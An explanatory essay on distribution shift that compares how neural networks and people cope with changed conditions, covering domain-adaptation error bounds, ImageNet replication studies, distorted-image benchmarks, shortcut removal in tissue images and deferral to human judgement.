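Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models that did very well on difficult tests could introduce a second programming error while fixing the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well will probably have the better career.

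Much of the evidence on learning from small amounts of data supports him. Networks trained on about as many words as a child hears learn grammar, but not the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples. Fine-tuned models can miss even the simplest consequence of what they have just learned. But people bring a lot of prior knowledge to each new task, so the comparison favours them less than it seems to. Sutskever mentions that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but he also recalls recognising cars perfectly well at the age of five, so the ten hours are only the last part of a driver's learning.

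The claim has held up less well as a description of what trained models can do with new problems, because they have succeeded at some that a system that only repeated familiar solutions could not have handled. The OpenAI model that disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture could not have copied the proof from its training data. The best models also went from failing to doing well within months at ARC-AGI-3, a set of wordless games whose rules players have to discover.

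These successes do not show that models now learn from as little experience as people do. Software can check proofs, so developers can give a model the equivalent of Sutskever's 10,000 hours in mathematics many times over. They could also have trained models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 once the format was public. A person who works out the rules of such a game usually remembers them the next day, but a model with fixed weights has to work them out again unless someone has saved its notes.

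## What happens when conditions change

Fixed weights do no harm as long as a network's inputs resemble its training data. When the inputs no longer resemble that data, which is called distribution shift, fixed weights can become a serious handicap. How serious depends partly on what has changed.

### Inputs, label frequencies and meanings

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the right answers stay the same. For example, a night camera's grey, half-cropped pictures still show tapirs, but they look little like the training photographs.

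The labels can also become more or less frequent. Suppose a network recognises 90% of tapirs and mistakes 10% of pigs for tapirs. With equal numbers of both, 90% of its "tapir" answers are right. In a forest with 99 pigs for every tapir, 10,000 animals would include 100 tapirs and 9,900 pigs, so the network would answer "tapir" correctly 90 times and wrongly 990 times. Only about 8% of these answers would be right, although the network classifies each kind of animal as accurately as before.

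Finally, the relation between input and label can change. Thin fried slices of potato are "crisps" in Britain and "chips" in the United States. A network trained on British labels would give American users the wrong word for the same pictures, and the pictures alone could not reveal the problem.

The kind of change can depend on what the learner relies on. Tapirs and pigs keep the same labels in a wildlife park, but for a network that sorts them by background, the relation between input and label no longer holds.

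### A limit on the new error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a learner can do in new conditions. For tasks with two labels,

new error ≤ old error + ½ × divergence + best joint error.

The divergence depends on the rules the learner could have learned. Any two of these rules disagree on some share of the old pictures and some share of the new ones. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two shares for any pair of rules. The best joint error is the smallest sum of old and new error rates for any one rule.

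Suppose a network is wrong on 2% of old pictures, half the divergence is 0.15, and the best joint rule is wrong on 1% of old pictures and 2% of new ones. The bound is then

0.02 + 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.20.

The same numbers show why this limit holds. On old pictures, the network and the joint rule disagree at most 3% of the time, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. Given the divergence, they can disagree up to 15 points more often on new pictures, or at most 18% of the time. The joint rule is wrong on 2% of the new pictures, so the network is wrong on at most 20%.

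With a few simple rules, the bound can be fairly tight. For the network that sorted tapirs and pigs by background, it gives 0.05 + 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.61, compared with an actual error of 0.50.

For deep networks it is usually too loose to use. A large network can represent so many rules that some pair will agree on nearly all the old pictures and disagree on nearly all the new ones, which pushes half the divergence towards 1. Engineers also can't calculate the joint error without labels from the new conditions, which they usually lack. And if they estimate the divergence from m unlabelled pictures of each kind, they have to add roughly

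4 × √(2d × ln(2m) / m),

where d is the largest number of examples that the available rules can label in every possible way. Since image networks can fit random labels, d is probably in the tens of thousands or more. With d = 50,000 and a million pictures, this term alone is 4.8, while an error rate can never exceed 1.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, used image tasks to test existing bounds on a network's error when conditions change, and found that none of the bounds ruled out any error rate. Terms for the limited size of the sample caused much of the looseness, and a newer kind of analysis tightened the bounds considerably. A bound in Tian's *Lecture 2* (2024) has separate terms for a change in the inputs and a change in the relation between input and label, but the input term alone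 can reach 2, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. Ilievski and colleagues note that no guarantee covers new conditions in general, so researchers have to test how well a network performs in them.

### ImageNet collected again

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested a very mild shift, using new test photographs collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. The accuracy of existing networks fell by 11% to 14%. Networks that had done better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones, by an even wider margin, so years of tuning to the old test set probably did not cause the drop.

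*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) gave people the same test. The task is odd for a person because it has 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog. Five people practised on original ImageNet photographs, using a 400-page guide. They then labelled 1,000 photographs from each test set, mixed together, over 28 days. Nearly a fifth of the original photographs had more than one right answer, such as "desk" and "laptop", so the researchers accepted any correct label.

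| Participant | Original photographs | New photographs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp network | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes network, also trained on a billion Instagram pictures | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

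The best networks were about as accurate as the people on the original photographs, but only the networks did clearly worse on the new ones. Participants A to C had seen the test photographs while checking labels at least six months earlier, but the scores of D and E, who had not seen them, fell just as little. All five co-wrote the study and took part in the final review of which labels were correct. This may have raised their scores, but it is not obvious why it would raise them more on the new photographs.

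*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the original drop to the new set's larger share of photographs with several right answers. This fits the results of Shankar and colleagues, who found smaller drops when they counted any of the right answers as correct, though a drop of five to eight points remained.

### Distorted pictures

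In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested much stronger changes. They showed people and three networks pictures from 16 categories, altered in twelve ways, including blur, noise and low contrast. People coped better than the networks with nearly all of the changes. Networks trained on one kind of distortion could beat people on it, but often failed on another, even when the two were kinds of noise that looked much alike to a person.

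In 2021, the same group reported in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that the best networks were now more accurate than people on most of the distorted sets. Many of these networks had trained on far more pictures. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so they might have done better with more time. The networks still tended to get different pictures wrong than people did.

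Measuring this requires an allowance for chance. If two observers are each right on 80% of pictures, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them by luck alone. Error consistency is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two observers agree in this sense on 84% of the pictures, their error consistency is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. A stricter measure, misclassification agreement, depends on how often they gave the same answer when both were wrong.

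### Whose mistakes resemble whose

It is hard to compare a given amount of blur with a given amount of noise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore measured each distortion by how much it harmed people's accuracy:

score = (average logit with distortion − average logit without) / standard deviation without.

The logit of an accuracy a is ln(a/(1 − a)). For undistorted pictures, the average logit was 2.14 and the standard deviation 0.28. If a distortion reduced everyone's accuracy to 70%, the logit would be 0.85 and the score would be −4.6, because 0.85 is 4.6 standard deviations below the average. The researchers divided the conditions into four levels of difficulty and left out the hardest, where people were guessing. They then compared people's mistakes with those of 31 networks.

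Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and use attention to relate them, made mistakes less like people's than convolutional networks did when the distortion was mild, but more like people's when it was severe. Vision-language models ranked high on this similarity at both levels. On average across the distortions, people's errors still agreed more with other people's than with any network's, although some networks came close on the stricter measure when the distortion was mild.

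The transformers often recognised clear pictures more accurately than the convolutional networks, but their mistakes on mildly distorted pictures were less like people's, so accuracy is a poor guide to the kinds of mistakes a network will make. Most of the purely visual networks were trained on ImageNet, and all 31 are older designs. The vision-language models also had different training data, so their advantage may not come from language.

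*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) examines whether observers confuse two categories more often in one direction than in the other. If an observer calls 10% of cats "dog" but only 4% of dogs "cat", the difference for this pair is 0.06. The human data were about 83,000 answers from the earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues. People showed a difference for 71% of category pairs, with an average size of 0.042, while networks showed one for only 54% of pairs, but with an average size of 0.141. Networks that were performing poorly thus tended to give the same few answers, while people's mistakes were more evenly spread.

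Even tiny differences counted, so chance variation could have raised the share of pairs. But averaged over all pairs, the difference was still about 0.075 for networks and 0.030 for people. Some networks trained on distorted pictures were more accurate than people and had weaker biases, of 0.025 to 0.030. But these biases appeared in only 50% to 58% of pairs, so training for robustness did not reproduce the human pattern.

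### How newer models cope

Vision-language models can now answer difficult questions about a picture and still fail when someone slightly alters it. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested four families of open models under 133 combinations of distortion and severity. Mild glass blur, which shifts small parts of a picture, lowered accuracy by about 8 points on average. Enlarging or warping pictures lowered it by up to 34 points, while some changes that look much worse to a person lowered it less. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, often changed their answers when a picture moved by a few pixels.

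Neither result includes a human comparison. *DistortBench* (2026) does, but it tests a different task, naming the distortion. The best of 18 models scored 61.9%, slightly above the average person's 60.2% and below the 65.7% that people reached by majority vote. The human sample was small, so the difference between the best model and the majority vote is uncertain.

Pictures from wearable cameras are a more practical test because they aren't carefully framed. Lin and colleagues cite the WearVQA benchmark, on which models answered only 24% to 52% of questions correctly. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the results reflect recent weaknesses rather than the current limit.

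### More data and more varied data

Artificial distortions are convenient to test, but training a network against them may not help it with natural changes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 networks in 213 test conditions. Networks that were robust to added noise or simulated weather often had little or no extra robustness to new collections of real photographs.

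The variety of training images seems to matter more than their quantity. CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021, stayed unusually accurate on sketches, unfamiliar viewpoints and other natural changes. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues varied parts of its training separately and found that the diversity of its images explained most of this advantage, while training with language contributed little or nothing.

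*A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025) shows the effect of variety in a much simpler task. Networks and 113 people looked at two bars in a chart and estimated the shorter one as a percentage of the longer. The networks could be much more accurate than people, but their errors depended on how far the test values were from the training values. When training included only a few different values, networks learned more reliably if those values were evenly spaced than if they were chosen at random.

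A network trained on varied data may succeed because fewer tests are unfamiliar to it, not because it has become better at handling unfamiliar things. This may be just as good for someone using the network, but the varied data will not help with a rare case that nobody thought to include.

### Removing a shortcut from tissue images

Engineers can also try to stop a network from relying on the wrong feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested five remedies with few images and a very strong shortcut, conditions a hospital might face.

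One task was to recognise breast cancer in microscope images from two hospitals. One hospital's images had a pink tint and the other's were more purple. The researchers selected 1,000 images so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. A network trained on 800 of these correctly classified 99% of the remaining 200, which had the same bias. On a test set with equal numbers of images from each combination of hospital and diagnosis, its accuracy was 55.3% overall and 9.2% on the worst of the four combinations.

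| Remedy | What it changes | Average accuracy | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each combination | 63.2% | 23.0% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to combinations with a high loss | 72.6% | 53.9% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the tint from the network's internal numbers | 72.1% | 62.6% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises the network for responding to the tint | 81.3% | 68.7% |
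| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Adds altered images with corrected labels | 78.7% | 45.9% |

All the remedies helped, but even with the best one, the network misclassified nearly a third of the images in the worst combination. All except the last required someone to record which hospital each image came from. An automatic method for discovering such groups did not work well enough on these images. The validation set had only two images of each rare combination, so accuracy on each could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which gave the researchers little basis for choosing settings.

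Counterfactual knowledge distillation is the method most like a parent correcting a child who is looking at the leaves. A program alters an image until the network changes its diagnosis, and a teacher decides whether the diagnosis should have changed. If only the tint is different, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. This method had the best average accuracy in six of the nine tests, but it did not help with a second version of the tissue task. The teacher in these tests was another network trained on unbiased data, but a hospital would need an expert in that role.

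The researchers had strengthened the bias in the tissue images on purpose. In another of their tasks, telling whether an ovarian follicle had started to grow, the bias occurred naturally. Growing follicles have more cells or layers of cells and are usually larger, so a network can use size as a shortcut. The uncorrected network was right on 84.5% of test images overall but on only 48.1% of the worst group. The best correction raised the worst group to 70.8%, but this figure is imprecise because there were only about 150 test images.

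Some newer methods do not need group labels. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) first train a network that favours whatever is easiest to learn, then a second one to learn what the first cannot. They use the losses of both to choose a varied tenth of the training pictures. On Waterbirds, a collection in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water, ordinary training on this tenth improved accuracy for the worst-performing group by 11.33%. The method assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the real feature. Changing a network's early training images, as in the visual diet modelled on infants' eyesight, can help without anyone identifying a particular shortcut.

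### Learning after deployment

Some changes need only a simple correction. In the forest with 99 pigs for every tapir, a network trained on equal numbers can multiply its odds by the new ratio:

new odds = old odds × (tapirs / pigs).

If the network gives "tapir" a probability of 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1. Multiplying them by 1/99 gives odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of 8%. This matches the share of "tapir" answers that were right. The correction requires a good estimate of the new frequencies, and it assumes that tapirs and pigs look the same as before.

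Unlabelled pictures can help when the inputs have changed. Many networks standardise their internal numbers using averages from training. In 2020 Steffen Schneider and colleagues recalculated these averages on distorted pictures without changing the weights. For a ResNet-50, this reduced a standard measure of error from 76.7 to 62.2, on a scale where an older network scores 100. But unlabelled pictures can't teach a network new names for things, such as "chips" for what the British call crisps.

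If a few labelled examples from the new conditions are available, engineers can combine them with the old ones. Ben-David and colleagues analysed training that minimises

α × error on new examples + (1 − α) × error on old examples,

where α is between 0 and 1. Apart from the effect of limited samples, this weighted error can differ from the error in the new conditions by at most (1 − α) × (½ × divergence + best joint error). In the earlier example, the limit is 0.18 if training uses only old examples and 0.09 if α is 0.5. Setting α to 1 removes this difference, but then the network depends entirely on a few examples and may just memorise them.

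Training a network only on new material can also make it get worse at what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A tapir network updated only with night pictures may get worse at recognizing tapirs in daytime pictures, so engineers usually mix in old examples. People sometimes adapt more easily. In 2004 Constance Clarke and Merrill Garrett found that listeners processed an unfamiliar foreign accent faster after hearing it for about a minute. They presumably did not have to relearn their own accent afterwards.

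### Where people fail

People's ability to cope with changed conditions has clear limits, and some of the best evidence comes from face recognition. In 2001 Christian Meissner and John Brigham combined results from nearly 5,000 participants. People were 1.4 times as likely to recognise a face they had seen before if it belonged to their own racial group, and 1.56 times as likely to mistake a new face for one they had seen if it belonged to another. Experience explains much of this difference. In 2005 Sandy Sangrigoli and colleagues tested adults born in Korea whom French families had adopted between the ages of three and nine. These adults recognised white faces better than Asian ones, as French people generally did.

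Faces are much harder to recognise upside down, even though all their features are still visible. In 1969 Robert Yin showed that inversion harms people's memory for faces more than for houses and other objects that they usually see upright. Rhea Diamond and Susan Carey later found a similarly large effect when dog experts looked at dogs, which suggests that the effect comes from long practice with upright examples. In 2007, however, Rachel Robbins and Elinor McKone found no such effect in another group of dog experts, so faces may be a special case.

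Expertise can also depend on familiar patterns. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to players for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. When the position came from a real game, a master correctly placed about 16 pieces and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the beginner, although later studies found that masters keep a small advantage. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues added a picture of a gorilla to lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to search the scans for small nodules, a familiar task for them. Twenty did not notice the gorilla, although it was 48 times the size of an average nodule.

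These are different kinds of failure. The radiologists could easily have recognised a gorilla, but they were attending to something else. The chess master lacked patterns that fitted the random board, a failure more like that of a network given inputs outside its training data. Ilievski and colleagues add stereotyping, in which people generalise too far.

### What counts as new to a person

Engineers can search a network's training data for blurred pictures, but nobody has a similar record of what a person has seen. Xu and colleagues point out that people do not have a finite, controlled set of training examples, so it is unclear which images would fall outside it. A person may never have seen a blurred photograph, but they have seen blurred objects through fog, through tears and as an infant.

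Their scale avoids this problem by measuring how hard a distortion is, but difficulty is not the same as unfamiliarity. Someone may struggle to see a familiar cup in a dark kitchen yet easily recognise a tapir in the first sketch of one they see. Sketches and quarter turns were among the few changes that did not reliably reduce people's accuracy in the data Xu and colleagues used. People might manage these because they generalise well, or because they have seen many drawings and have often looked at things while lying on their side.

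The comparison with ImageNet networks probably overstates how far people generalise beyond experience, because the five people who labelled the new ImageNet photographs had spent decades seeing objects in other settings. But this does not explain why a network that had also trained on a billion varied pictures still lost almost six points of accuracy.

### Noticing the unfamiliar and asking for help

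A learner that recognises an unfamiliar case can avoid a mistake by asking. An ordinary classifier cannot answer "something else", because its probabilities have to add up to 1 across the labels it was trained on. If the tapir network's labels do not include okapis, it will still give a picture of an okapi the name of another animal.

Engineers can have the network pass a case to a person when its probability of being right falls below a threshold. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as consulting a person, the threshold should be 90%. This works only if the network's probabilities are accurate, and they often become less accurate under distribution shift. In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that networks with ReLUs can assign a label a probability close to 1 for inputs far from anything in their training data. This happens because, far enough away, the scores grow in proportion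 to the input. Scores of 2 and 1 for two labels give the first a probability of 0.73, while 20 and 10 give it 0.99995, even though the network has had no further training. An agent that has learned the wrong goal, like those that ran past the coin, may show no uncertainty.

A system that defers to people too often also causes problems. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues described how 11 clinics in Thailand used a Google system that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 pictures as too low in quality, often because nurses had taken them in poor light. Some patients then had to see a specialist elsewhere, even though a nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. Rejecting these pictures was safer than guessing, but it left patients to deal with the effects of the changed conditions.

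Children start to ask for help before they can say much. In 2016, Louise Goupil and colleagues had 20-month-olds watch an adult hide a toy and then, after a delay, asked them to point to where it was. Some of the children had learned that they could look to a parent for help. These children asked for help more often when they could not know where the toy was or had to remember its location for longer, and they made fewer mistakes than children without this option.

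Adults are not always good at noticing what they don't know. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The ratings fell after people tried to explain how the devices worked. Believing that you know a subject well can make the problem worse. In 2015 Stav Atir and colleagues found that people who thought they knew a lot about personal finance were more likely to claim familiarity with financial terms the researchers had invented.

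In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The models did this well on the kinds of question they had trained on. On new kinds of task, their predictions were still informative, but the probabilities were less accurate. A fixed probability threshold for requesting help would therefore have worked least well on the tasks where help was most likely to be needed.
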